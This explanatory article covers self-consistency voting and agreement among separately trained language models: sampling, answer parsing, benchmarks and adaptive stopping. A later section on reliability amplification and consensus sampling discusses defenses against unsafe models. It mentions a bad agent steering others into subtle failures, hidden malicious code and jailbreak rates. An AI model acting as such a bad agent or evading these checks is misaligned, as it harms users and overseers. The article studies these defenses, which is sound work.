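# Self-consistency sampling and agreement between separately trained models on questions with one correct answer

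## Two ways to use agreement: many samples or many models

A single-answer question, such as a sum or a multiple-choice question with one right option, has exactly one correct final answer. A language model can give different answers when asked such a question twice. When it does, we know that at least one answer is wrong, even if we don't know the correct one. Two families of methods try to make further use of this fact.

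One way to use agreement is self-consistency, which Wang, Wei and colleagues introduced in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022). It samples many answers to the same question from one model and returns the most common one. The other way is to train several models separately and either use the answer they agree on or reward them during training for agreeing. Wang and colleagues called their method a "self-ensemble" to distinguish it from the older practice of ensembling, which trains multiple models and combines their outputs.

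Taking a vote among one model's responses helps if its wrong answers vary while its right ones agree, whereas checking for agreement between separately trained models helps if they make mistakes in different places. Whether single-answer questions always require separately trained models depends on what sort of mistakes models make, which has to be determined by experiment.

### How a model produces a random answer

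A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the question and everything written so far. Software picks one token, appends it, and runs the model again, until it picks a token that marks the end of the response. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the same question gets the same response every time. Sampling draws each token at random according to the probabilities, and one complete response drawn this way is called a sample.

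Temperature sets how adventurous the draw is. Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, a textbook, give the usual formula. If u_i is the score of token i and T is the temperature, the probability of drawing that token is

p_i = exp(u_i / T) / Σ_j exp(u_j / T)

If two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at a temperature of 1, they have probabilities of roughly 0.94 and 0.06 at a temperature of 0.5, and 0.67 and 0.33 at a temperature of 2. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding. Very unlikely tokens can derail a response, so practitioners often exclude them before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose total probability reaches a chosen threshold. A higher temperature makes responses more varied, but past some point it also makes them worse.

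On difficult questions, the model usually writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a model with six billion parameters on school arithmetic. It solved 20.6 percent of the problems when it wrote out its reasoning, but only 5.2 percent when it had to answer straight away. Much of the randomness also comes from the reasoning. Each step depends on the ones before it, so a slightly different choice of words early on can lead to a different calculation. Cobbe and colleagues observed that solutions that went off course soon became unrecoverable.

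Counting answers requires separating them from the reasoning. The prompt specifies a fixed phrase, such as "The answer is", and a short program extracts whatever follows it. Many newer models put special markers around their reasoning, so that a program can remove it and show the user only the conclusion. Two samples then agree if their final answers match, even if their reasoning differs or is wrong in one of them. Xiao and Zhu give the example of a model solving 2x + 4 = 10. It states that x must be half of 10, which is 5, then subtracts 2 without justification and arrives at 3. A vote over final answers counts this correct answer in full, despite the faulty reasoning.

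### Training in outline

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. They start out random. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text, and each wrong prediction changes the weights slightly. The text already contains the correct next token, so no human needs to label anything. Fine-tuning continues this process on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions with worked solutions, and makes similar responses more likely.

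Reinforcement learning does not need example solutions for the model to copy. The model samples several responses to a question, each response is scored, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. One common variant compares each score with the group's average, so that responses scoring above it become more likely. In mathematics, the score often comes from comparing the response with a known correct answer. When nobody has the answer, a developer can instead reward agreement with the majority answer, taken either from the model's own samples or from another model's. The majority answer is the most frequent one, even if it gets less than half the votes. The update makes the rewarded answer more likely whether or not it is correct.

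### Two things called a seed

Computers generate random numbers from a starting number called the seed, and researchers in this field use the word in two senses. The sampling seed determines which tokens the software draws when a trained model responds. Changing it produces another response from the same model, with the same weights.

A training seed acts earlier and gives a different model. In *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) define it by what it controls in pretraining, which is the random starting weights and the order in which the model sees the data. They pretrained 45 new models, using nine new seeds at each of five sizes and keeping the rest of the recipe the same. A training seed can also be applied later, during fine-tuning. In *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026), fine-tuning one parent model with two different seeds gave average scores of 68.9 and 69.3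 on a set of language-understanding tasks. The two models are separately trained in the sense that their weights changed independently during fine-tuning, but they share all of their pretraining and so probably share many of their mistakes.

Models that differ only in their random seed can have nearly the same average score. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three ordinarily pretrained models of three billion parameters averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 across a range of tests. But *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that models of 1.3 billion parameters varied greatly in benchmark accuracy over eight seeds, and that much of the variation remained when the order of the data stayed fixed and only the starting weights changed. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel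 (2025) compared next-token probabilities instead of scores. Models with different seeds first became more alike, then less alike, and afterwards only the larger ones became more alike again. Average scores also don't show whether two models miss the same questions, which anyone who wants to use their agreement needs to know.

### One question, both ways

Wang and colleagues include a question about Henry, who makes two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. How far did he ride between the stops? The second stop is at mile 45, so the answer is 25 miles.

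PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time, got this wrong under greedy decoding. It subtracted 20 from 60 without accounting for the second stop being before the finish, and answered 40. Two sampled responses from the same model both reached 25. One subtracted 20 and 15 from 60, while the other first worked out where the second stop was. Greedy decoding can miss the model's most likely answer because it follows only one reasoning path, while an answer's probability is the total probability of all the paths that lead to it. So 25 can be more likely overall even though the greedy path leads to 40.

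Suppose that six of ten samples from one model end in 25, three in 40, and one in 45. The response ending in 45 found the second stop but did not subtract the first. Self-consistency returns 25. All ten samples came from the same weights, so the vote estimates which answer this model is most likely to give. Another hundred samples would make that estimate more precise, but they would not show whether a different model agrees.

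The other procedure samples one answer from each of three models trained from different seeds. Two answer 25 and the third answers 40. The majority answer is again 25, but this time it came from two different sets of weights. The third model may get this question wrong nearly every time, or it may have had an unlucky draw, and one response isn't enough to distinguish the two. Determining whether the models really differ requires several samples from each.

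### Chance, systematic and shared errors

The three samples that ended in 40 are chance errors, which are wrong answers that a model gives some of the time but not most of the time. Voting corrects these well, and even strong models make them. The research organisation Epoch AI examined competition problems by difficulty and found that OpenAI's GPT-5, a model from 2025, scored more than 67 percent on problems in a fairly hard band, yet solved every one of them at least once in four attempts. Epoch AI attributed the remaining gap to reliability. That is a reasonable reading, but a vote could still have picked a wrong answer on some of those problems, because one success in four attempts is not a majority.

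If the invented counts are changed so that eight of the ten samples end in 40 and only two in the correct answer, 25, the error is now systematic. The model is most likely to answer 40, so drawing more samples only makes that answer look more certain. The vote alone can't reveal the problem, because an eight-to-two majority for 25 would look just as confident.

A separately trained model might expose that error if it interprets the question correctly. If it also fails to account for where the second stop was and answers 40, the two models have a shared error, which is the same wrong answer from several separately trained models. Shared errors are defined by comparing models, so this label can overlap with the other two. Two models may both be systematically wrong in the same way, or both may happen to make the same mistake when each is sampled only once. Repeated sampling exposes coincidental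 errors. If the error is systematic in every model, voting among them won't remove it.

Disagreement supports a firmer conclusion than agreement, because different answers to a question with one correct answer cannot all be right. If the largest group of matching answers among n responses has m members, at least n − m responses are wrong. In the split of six, three and one, at least four of the ten samples are wrong, even if the true answer is 40 or one that no sample gave. Among the three models, at least one is wrong. When the vote is unanimous, this minimum is zero and gives no information, because the responses may all be right or all contain the same mistake.

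Agreement can still be good evidence, depending on how easily the samples or models could have reached the same wrong answer. Two models that guess at random among four options will match a quarter of the time, and if they guess among the whole numbers from 0 to 999, they will match once in a thousand times. But models seldom guess at random. Anyone who skims the second sentence of the bicycle question could easily answer 40, and having a thousand possible answers does little to prevent false agreement if the models all tend to make the same mistake.

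### The tests

Most of the experiments on these methods use a handful of public tests.

- GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 school word problems, some 1,000 of them for testing, that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic and end in one number. Cobbe and colleagues, who made it, estimate that fewer than 2 percent contain a serious flaw.
- MATH-500 is a random selection of 500 problems from the test portion of MATH, a larger collection of competition mathematics. It goes back to *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), whose authors moved the other 4,500 test problems into their training data.
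- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a three-hour competition for strong high-school students. According to the MAA, the Mathematical Association of America, it has 15 questions, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. There are two versions a year, so "AIME 2025" means 30 questions.
- GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. As Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page explains, these are the ones that expert validators got right and that at most one in three non-experts did. The human expert baseline is 69.7 percent, according to UK Government BEIS's *GPQA* page.
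- MMLU-Pro covers 14 subjects, from law to engineering, in 12,032 questions with up to ten options. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *MMLU-Pro*, had a language model write many of the extra wrong options, and then had experts remove those that turned out to be correct as well.

Test makers have to work to ensure that a question has exactly one correct answer. If two options are both right, two models can disagree without either being wrong.

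The best models now answer nearly every question correctly on several of these tests. Vals AI's *AIME* page, which the company archived because scores had saturated, lists a top score of 98.13 percent from April 2026, and Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* page puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 96.3 percent. Voting can correct very few errors at that level, so researchers who want to study errors on these questions have to use weaker models. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, a news report on the retirement of MMLU-Pro and AIME 2025 from one widely used index, names contamination as a possible reason for high scores, meaning that the test questions may have been in the training data. That would complicate a study of agreement, because separately trained models that had all seen the answers would agree whether or not any of them could solve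 the problem.

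## Deciding whether a task's answers can be counted

Voting requires a program that can check whether two answers are the same. A program can easily compare numbers such as 25 and 40 in the bicycle question, but it is hard to define "the same answer" for a question like "Should I buy a horse?" The first practical step is therefore to sort the task by how its answers can be compared.

### Four kinds of answer

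The easiest tasks end in a number or an option letter, and two answers match if their characters match.

Other tasks have one correct answer that people write in many ways. One half, for example, can appear as 1/2, 0.5 or 50 percent. Software can still count these answers, but it has to convert them to a standard form first.

Programs are harder to compare because two programs that do the same job may share almost no code. The usual solution is to run them on the same inputs and compare their outputs.

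What remains is open-ended text, such as advice, summaries and stories, where many different responses are acceptable.

An answer can be easy to compare without being the only correct one. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) sorts tasks into eight categories by which differences between responses matter to a user. "What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?" and "Name one Spanish-speaking country" fall into separate categories. Both get short answers that a program can match, but two models can give different correct answers to the second question, so disagreement there doesn't show that either model made a mistake.

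Some questions seem to have one answer but don't. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the year of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, while Malaysia, which also included Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore, was formed in 1963. Either year is defensible unless the question specifies the event.

### How equivalent answers split the vote

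Suppose a model answers a factual question in free text. It gives the correct answer in five different wordings, each 16 percent of the time, and one wrong answer in a single wording 20 percent of the time. A single sample is correct with probability 5 × 0.16 = 0.80. But a vote that compares answers character by character counts each wording as a separate answer, so the wrong answer has the largest share.

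More samples make this worse. Out of 1,000 samples, the wrong answer should get about 200 votes and each correct wording about 160, so the wrong answer wins more than nine times in ten. In general, if the acceptable answers have total probability a, split evenly among k wordings, a wrong answer with probability w wins a vote over many samples whenever w > a/k.

The model gives the right answer four times as often as the wrong one, so the mistake comes from the counting and not from a systematic error in the model. Merging the five wordings fixes it. Merging does not help if the five are really different answers, such as five good ideas for a present, because they should stay separate and a bad idea at 20 percent would still win.

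### Grouping by meaning

One replacement for exact matching is to group responses that mean roughly the same thing. *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (Ahmed and Elafifi, 2026) tests a version in which a separate model first turns each sample into an embedding, a long list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software starts with every sample in its own group and keeps merging the two closest groups. It then finds the sharpest jump in distance between one merge and the next, and undoes the merges beyond that jump. Finally, it returns the most central response in the largest group, the one most similar on average to the others.

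On 200 problems from MATH-500, this raised a three-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 59 percent with one sample to 67.5 percent with 32. For mathematics, however, Ahmed and Elafifi grouped only the extracted final answers, and an ordinary vote did exactly as well on a smaller set of problems. On open-ended prompts, another language model scored the answers on a ten-point scale, and none of the three models tested gained more than 0.30 points.

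The samples had too little variety for voting to help. On the median open-ended prompt, 97 percent of the samples fell into one group, compared with 38 percent for the same model before instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Raising the temperature restored some variety but lowered quality by 0.81 points, of which voting recovered only 0.17. The 97 percent may overstate the sameness, since responses that share a template but differ in substance can fall into one group.

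Ontalvilla, Azkune and Ormazabal (2026), in *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency*, grouped complete responses, including the reasoning. Compared with picking a response at random, this raised scores by up to 17 points on MATH-500 and up to 4 on a set of programming tasks. On news summaries, it raised a measure of word overlap with a reference summary by about one point. Grouping can therefore work without extracting an answer, although it helped most on the math problems, which do have an answer to extract.

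### Letting a model choose

Another option is to have the language model compare the answers. Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, put all the samples into one prompt and asked the model to select the most consistent response. With eight samples from PaLM 2-L, a Google model, this scored 90.2 percent on GSM8K, against 90.4 for an ordinary vote. It also handled answers that a vote could not, such as lists of names that differed in every sample, by choosing the list whose entries appeared most often in the others.

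With 16 samples, the method's accuracy on GSM8K fell, which Chen and colleagues attributed to the long prompt and the model's imperfect ability to count. The method did worse in later tests on other models. On Ahmed and Elafifi's small maths set, it scored 12 points lower with 16 samples than a single sample did, though with only 50 problems the size of that loss is very uncertain. *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (2025) includes an example in which the model compared answers to a word problem step by step, but gave a verdict on candidate programs without doing so.

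*Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* (Oh and Lee, 2026) returns to embeddings but trains them for the purpose. Its method, Latent Self-Consistency, appends six special "summary tokens" to each finished response and averages the model's internal values at those tokens to produce the response's embedding. Training moves the embeddings of responses that reach the same answer closer together and pushes the others apart. It adjusts only the summary tokens, not the model's own weights.

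Each response i then gets a score from its similarity S_ij to every other response j:

w_i = (1 / (N − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} exp(S_ij / 0.5)

The response with the highest score is selected, and the exponential in the formula favours a few close matches over many partial ones. Among ten responses, one with a similarity of 1 to four others and 0 to the remaining five would score 3.84, while one with a similarity of 0.45 to all nine others would score 2.46. A plain average would rank the second slightly higher (0.45 against 0.44).

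Oh and Lee also show why the special training matters. With Llama 3.1 8B on MATH, an ordinary vote scored 52.5 percent and Latent Self-Consistency 52.6, but replacing the summary tokens with a general-purpose sentence encoder lowered the score to 43.9. Two solutions that differ in one digit are very similar as texts, so a general encoder is unlikely to separate them. Over six short-answer tests and three models, Latent Self-Consistency stayed within 0.3 points of the ordinary vote on average, sometimes above and sometimes below. It added less than one percent to the running time, while Universal Self-Consistency added between 7 and 18 percent. Latent Self-Consistency is therefore useful in systems that handle both short and long answers, but counting is enough for systems that handle only single-answer questions.

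A scorer rates each response without comparing it to the others, and the procedure of returning the highest-rated response is called best-of-N. The scorer can be a separately trained model, like the verifiers that Cobbe and colleagues built for school arithmetic, or a measure of how certain the answering model was of its own words. There are no votes for equivalent wordings to split, and a correct answer that appears only once can still win. But a wrong answer can also win if it scores well, and every additional sample is another chance for one to appear. When Ontalvilla and colleagues used the model's own certainty to choose among Llama 8B's answers on MATH-500, accuracy dropped by roughly four points between 16 samples and 256, a decline that did not occur with grouping.

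### Approval instead of a majority

This leaves open what to do when the acceptable answers really are different. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, faced that problem in 2016 when he proposed reliability amplification, a way to make a usually well-behaved AI agent more reliable.

Redundant computation, an old engineering method, runs a calculation three times and takes the majority result. If each run fails independently with probability ε, at least two of the three fail with probability 3ε² − 2ε³, which is about 0.03 percent when ε is 1 percent. But the method works only if all correct runs produce the same output.

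Christiano's scheme draws three agents at random from a distribution in which a small fraction ε are bad. The agents discuss the task, and each proposes an action. They then hold an approval vote, in which each agent approves every proposal it finds acceptable. The software picks at random among the proposals with the most approvals. Suppose two good agents suggest different presents for Mother's Day, while a bad agent suggests something harmful. A majority vote would end in a three-way tie. In an approval vote, the good agents approve each other's ideas as well as their own, so each good idea gets at least two approvals and the harmful idea gets only one.

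This depends on good agents recognising good proposals better than chance. If they can't, the choice among the three is random. The group includes a bad agent with probability about 3ε, and that agent's proposal is chosen a third of the time, so the failure rate is back to about ε.

Christiano named three respects in which the problem is harder than redundant computation:

- **Agreeing on one of many good answers.** If an agent picks at random among 99 good answers and one bad one, and agents with good answers cannot agree with each other, there may be no way to get the error rate below 1 percent.
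- **Balanced abilities.** A bad agent that is much more capable than the others could steer them towards a failure too subtle for them to foresee.
- **Less time to think.** Agents that have to criticise each other's proposals have less time for the task itself.

In tasks with several steps, each good agent may have its own plan. If the group follows one agent's first step and that agent later fails, the others may not know how to continue, so the agents have to agree on a plan as well as an action.

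The scheme also assumes that failures come from a rare bad agent rather than a hard question. If nearly every agent would misread the bicycle question, they would approve the wrong answer, 40, as readily as they would vote for it.

### Consensus sampling

Approval voting relies on the agents' judgement. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) instead uses the probability that each model would produce a given output, which a computer can calculate directly. Multiplying a model's token probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole text, even if another model wrote it. Two models may never write the same paragraph, but these probabilities still show whether each might plausibly have written the other's.

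The procedure takes k models, a number s of them that the user assumes to be safe, and a limit of R attempts. It does not need to know which models are the safe ones. On each attempt, it picks a model at random, samples an output y, and computes the probability that each of the k models gives to y. It accepts y with probability

(average of the s smallest probabilities) / (average of all k probabilities)

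If it rejects y, it tries again. After R rejections, it abstains and returns nothing.

Suppose there are three models and two are assumed safe. If they give an output probabilities of 0.10, 0.08 and 0.06, the two smallest average 0.07 and all three average 0.08, so the procedure accepts the output with probability 0.07/0.08, or 87.5 percent of the time. If one model gives an output a probability of 0.30 and the others give it 0.0001 each, the procedure accepts it about once in a thousand times, so a single model can rarely get an output accepted when the others would almost never produce it.

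Kalai and colleagues prove that, for any set of unsafe outputs, even one nobody has specified in advance, the chance of returning an unsafe output is at most R times the average chance among the s safest models. If the safe models would each produce hidden malicious code once in a million responses, ten attempts (R = 10) limit the risk to one in 100,000. The guarantee is much weaker for common failures. In a talk with the same title as the paper, *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai (2025) suggested that a model of the time might have a 5 percent chance of being jailbroken (tricked into ignoring its safety training). At that rate, ten attempts would limit the risk only to 50 percent.

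How often the procedure abstains depends on the overlap between models. The overlap of two models is the sum, over all possible outputs, of the smaller of their two probabilities. It is 1 if the models are identical and 0 if they never produce the same output. With three models, two of which are safe and have an overlap of 0.2, the chance of abstaining after R attempts is at most 0.9^R, which is about 35 percent for ten attempts and half a percent for fifty. However, the bound on risk grows with every attempt.

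Short answers can overlap a great deal. Suppose one model answers the bicycle question with 25 in 70 percent of samples and 40 in the rest, while another gives 25 in 40 percent and 40 in 60. Their overlap is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, of which 0.3 is on the wrong answer, 40. With s set to 1, consensus sampling's outputs would be right 57 percent of the time, hardly better than the 55 percent from picking a model at random. The method protects against rare outputs that only some models would produce, so it gives little protection against an ordinary mistake that several models share.

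Long texts have the opposite problem, because small differences in style accumulate and the overlap can shrink exponentially with length. In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) tried consensus sampling on two fine-tuned copies of one model. Both had learned to end their responses with a joke, but one began every response with "Eagle:" and the other with "Topaz:". When set to assume only one safe model, it abstained on every request. Comparing the models token by token kept the joke in about 95 percent of responses and never kept the prefixes. But when one model introduced its jokes with "Joke:" and the other with "Humor:", vote splitting occurred again, and the token-by-token method kept only 5 of 128 jokes. Letting similar continuations support each other raised the count to 111.

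*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a variant that never abstains. After R rejections, it returns one of the better-supported outputs it rejected. The paper also proves a bound on this variant's risk, but the bound includes the chance that all R attempts fail. When the models hardly overlap, that chance is close to one, so the bound offers little protection exactly when the original method would have returned nothing.

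### What a reward for identical answers removes

The kind of task also matters when a developer rewards agreement during training. When a question has only one correct answer, any variety among final answers means that at least one is wrong. Training that reduces this variety loses nothing of value if the majority answer is correct, but it can remove the correct answer if the majority is wrong. The reasoning can still vary, since the reward depends only on the final answer. In one example from Jain and colleagues, the task is to find how many divisors 196 has. A model can reach the answer, nine, by listing them all or by working from the prime factors.

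For other tasks, the same reward would remove good answers along with bad ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, collected 750 responses from 15 models to the prompt "Write a metaphor about time". A river appeared in 80.5 percent of them. Other metaphors included a sculptor, a pickpocket, a glacier and a candle, some of them in the same response as the river. A reward for matching the majority would favour the river, though a candle is also an acceptable metaphor.

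A prompt can have more than one response that most people accept. Chua and colleagues had 20 Malaysians rate responses to 107 prompts about local life. Each prompt had three responses, and three people judged each response separately as acceptable or not. On 79 percent of the prompts, at least two responses won majority approval. The response in one of the three positions was the top response on only 14 prompts but had majority approval on 73. The prompts were chosen to invite disagreement, so the share would be lower for everyday questions. But on prompts like these, rewarding only the top response would train a model away from answers that most raters had accepted.

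## Running self-consistency: sampling, extracting and counting

Self-consistency requires no training or second model. Its steps are simple, but a careless choice at any step can change which answer is selected.

### From prompt to vote

The prompt should ask for reasoning and a fixed closing phrase. Wang and colleagues put worked examples before each question (eight for arithmetic), each ending with "The answer is" and the result. Voting also works without examples. When PaLM-540B received only a general instruction to reason, a vote over 40 samples raised its GSM8K score from 43.0 to 69.2 percent. Each sample should come from a new request with the same prompt. If the context includes earlier responses, the model may repeat them, and the votes are no longer independent.

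The temperature must be above zero, or nearly every response will be the same. Wang and colleagues used 0.5 for two of their models and 0.7 for the others, and found that the setting made little difference. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.7 to 1.0 as the typical range. The user also sets a maximum length, and a response that reaches it before stating an answer leaves nothing to extract. This matters most for models that reason at length. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, allowed 32,768 tokens per response, while Mehta (2026), in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, allowed 1,024.

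Next, a short program called a parser extracts the answer. Wang and colleagues' parser took the first number after "The answer is". Mehta's parser looked first for an answer in a typeset box, then for the phrase "the answer is", then for a number after an equals sign at the end of a line. If all three failed, it took the last number in the response. These fallbacks recover answers in an unexpected format, but the last number may be only an intermediate result.

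The program then normalises the answers by removing formatting that doesn't affect their value, such as commas, currency signs and trailing zeros. Answers that these rules can't match need the grouping methods described earlier.

What remains is counting. If a_i is the answer extracted from response i, and there are m responses, the majority answer is

â = argmax_a Σ_{i=1}^{m} 1[a_i = a]

The bracket equals 1 if response i's answer is a, and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts the votes for a. The argmax picks the answer with the most votes.

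Suppose a school buys 48 chairs at $25 each and a model has to work out the total, which is $1,200. In four of ten samples, the model multiplies 48 by 20, gets 960, and leaves out the remaining $5 per chair. Another sample reaches the length limit just after the model writes 960 as an intermediate step.

| End of the response | Samples | Parser that stops at a comma | Parser that removes commas |
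|---|---|---|---|
| "The answer is 1200" | 3 | 1200 | 1200 |
| "The answer is $1,200" | 2 | 1 | 1200 |
| "The answer is 960" | 4 | 960 | 960 |
| "48 × 20 = 960", then cut off | 1 | no vote | no vote |
| **Majority answer** | | **960, with 4 votes** | **1200, with 5 votes** |

The first parser reads "$1,200" as 1, so the wrong answer wins by four votes to three. Removing the commas gives the correct answer five votes. If the parser also fell back on the last number in a response, the unfinished sample would count for 960, and the vote would end in a tie.

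Better parsing doesn't help when the model's most common answer is wrong. *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking* (Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues, 2026) reports a tally for the question of who wrote *Intensity*, a novel by Dean Koontz. Of 99 responses, 47 named Stephen King and 42 named Koontz. One more named "steven king", which the program counted separately. Correcting the spelling would have increased King's lead.

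### Ties and missing answers

An odd number of samples prevents ties only if there are no more than two different answers. Five samples can still split two, two and one. A program can break the tie at random or, like Mehta's, take whichever of the tied answers came first. The second rule is fair as long as "first" refers to the order in which the program requested the samples. If the program sorts the answers alphabetically, it will always choose option A over option B, and if it uses the order in which responses finish, it will favour answers that need little reasoning. The program can avoid the problem by drawing more samples until one answer leads, but this takes some extra computation.

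A response without a usable answer normally gets no vote. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) and *Best-of-∞* (Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada, 2026) both use this rule. Komiyama and colleagues note that the rule benefits some of the weaker models. In an extreme case, a model might finish only 6 of 100 responses and still look unanimous because those 6 agree, so a study should also report how many responses contained an answer.

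Counting invalid answers distorts the results too. On a test with four options, one of Althoubi's models seemed to give 20 different answers. Removing the responses that matched none of the options left four distinct answers.

### The original experiments

Wang and colleagues tested self-consistency on UL2-20B, LaMDA-137B, PaLM-540B and two versions of GPT-3. They drew 40 samples per question, repeated this ten times, and compared the average accuracy with that of one greedy response. PaLM-540B's accuracy rose on every test in the table, though by very different amounts.

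| Test | Type of question | One greedy response (%) | Vote over 40 samples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School word problems | 56.5 | 74.4 |
| AQuA | Multiple-choice algebra | 35.8 | 48.3 |
| SVAMP | Short arithmetic word problems | 79.0 | 86.6 |
| StrategyQA | Yes-or-no questions that combine several facts | 75.3 | 81.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | School science | 85.2 | 88.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 79.0 | 80.7 |

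Weaker models gained less on GSM8K. LaMDA-137B rose from 17.1 to 27.7 percent, and UL2-20B from 4.1 to 7.3. On a puzzle about joining the last letters of four words, UL2-20B scored zero with and without voting.

The accuracy of a vote over 40 responses depended on how they were generated. Wang and colleagues also collected 40 greedy responses from LaMDA-137B, changing only the order of the worked examples in the prompt. Voting over these gave 19.2 percent accuracy on GSM8K, compared with 27.7 percent for voting over 40 sampled responses.

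The baseline affects how large the gain from voting looks, because one random sample is often worse than one greedy response. On AQuA, UL2-20B scored 23.6 percent with greedy decoding, an average of 19.7 with one sample, and 24.9 with a vote over five. Voting therefore added about one point over the greedy response and five over a single sample. Many later studies use the single sample as their baseline.

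Wang and colleagues also tried giving more weight to responses that the model considered more probable. A response's probability shrinks as it gets longer, so a few short responses can dominate the vote. With these weights, PaLM-540B scored only 59.9 percent on GSM8K. Adjusting for length gives a response of K tokens the weight

exp((1/K) Σ_{k=1}^{K} log p_k)

where p_k is the probability of its k-th token. This scored 74.1 percent, against 74.4 for plain counting. The adjusted weights were nearly equal across responses, so they rarely changed the winner. Althoubi's much larger test in 2026 also found no reliable gain over plain counting from confidence-weighted votes.

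### How the error falls with more samples

Wang and colleagues advised starting with 5 or 10 samples, which capture most of the gain. Feng, Alonso and Odonnat (2025), in *Optimal Self-Consistency for Efficient Reasoning with Large Language Models*, worked out how fast the remaining error falls. Let p₁ be the probability of the model's most likely answer and p₂ that of the runner-up. The chance that a vote over x samples fails to return the most likely answer is at most

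exp(−x((√p₁ − √p₂)² + ε))

where ε is a correction that approaches zero as x grows. Feng and colleagues call (√p₁ − √p₂)² the margin. If the two probabilities are 0.6 and 0.3, the margin is 0.051, and about 90 samples bring the bound down to 1 percent (ignoring ε). If they are 0.45 and 0.40, the margin is only 0.0015, and the same bound takes about 3,100 samples. These are worst-case figures, so fewer samples often suffice. In experiments with three models, the measured rate at which the error fell closely followed the margin, with correlations between 0.86 and 1.00.

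The bound applies to the model's most likely answer, whether or not it is correct. When that answer is wrong, the chance of a correct result shrinks exponentially.

The error falls more slowly over a whole test than on a single question. Easy questions settle after a few samples, and the remaining error comes increasingly from questions with tiny margins. Feng and colleagues show that, for a broad class of tests, the density of questions with margin m is proportional to 1/√m near zero. Averaging the single-question error over such a test gives

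∫ e^(−mx) m^(−1/2) dm ∝ x^(−1/2)

Halving the error therefore takes four times as many samples. This again applies only to questions whose most likely answer is correct. When Feng and colleagues included all questions, the error still fell steadily on tests with free-form answers, but it often rose and fell on multiple-choice tests. The claim in *The Hitchhiker's Guide* that accuracy always improves with more samples is therefore wrong.

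### Stopping once the lead is safe

When every question gets the same number of samples, most of the samples for easy questions are unnecessary. If the first five answers agree, another 35 are unlikely to change the result. Adaptive methods count the answers as they sample and stop when the most common answer is unlikely to change.

Adaptive-Consistency, which Aggarwal and colleagues proposed in 2023, looks only at the two most frequent answers. If they have n₁ and n₂ votes, the estimated probability that the runner-up is really the more likely of the two is

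∫_0^{1/2} Beta(x; n₁ + 1, n₂ + 1) dx

Beta is a standard distribution for an unknown share, here the leader's share of the votes for either answer. With a threshold of 5 percent, sampling stops after four matching answers, when the estimate is 3.1 percent. If one answer differs, sampling stops at six votes to one, when the estimate is 3.5 percent. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (Loo, 2025) cites up to 7.9 times fewer samples with this method, with accuracy falling by less than 0.1 percent.

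Checking after every sample gives a wrong answer several chances to be briefly ahead, so the real risk of stopping on it can exceed the threshold. Feng and colleagues tested a stricter rule, PPR-1v1, that allows for repeated checks. With two possible answers and a 5 percent error target, it needs eight matching answers to stop instead of four. It did worse than Adaptive-Consistency when samples were scarce but sometimes better when they were plentiful.

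Komiyama and colleagues allow for answers that have not appeared yet. After each sample, their program uses the counts to simulate many plausible sets of answer probabilities, treating unseen answers as if they had 0.3 of a vote. P is the share of these simulations in which the current leader is the model's most likely answer. If s different answers have appeared so far, the strength of the evidence, called the Bayes factor, is approximately

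BF = s × P / (1 − P)

The Bayes factor is 38 when there are two different answers and P is 95 percent. Sampling stops when the Bayes factor passes a threshold the user sets, or after 100 samples.

On MATH-500, with OpenAI's small open model GPT-OSS-20B, this rule took an average of three samples to match the accuracy of a fixed ten, and about ten to match a fixed hundred. It saved a smaller share of tokens than of samples, because it stops early mainly on easy questions, whose responses tend to be short.

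A program can also use the model's confidence to decide when to stop sampling. *Reliability-Aware Adaptive Self-Consistency for Efficient Sampling in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a method that accepts the first response if the model is confident enough in it. Otherwise, it continues sampling and gives confident responses more weight. On GSM8K with Gemma-3-4B, this used about 70 percent less compute than standard self-consistency. Confidence can therefore reduce the compute needed for a vote even if it seldom improves the winning answer. But none of these rules can detect a systematic error, since they test only whether the leading answer is the model's preferred one.

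### A million steps without an error

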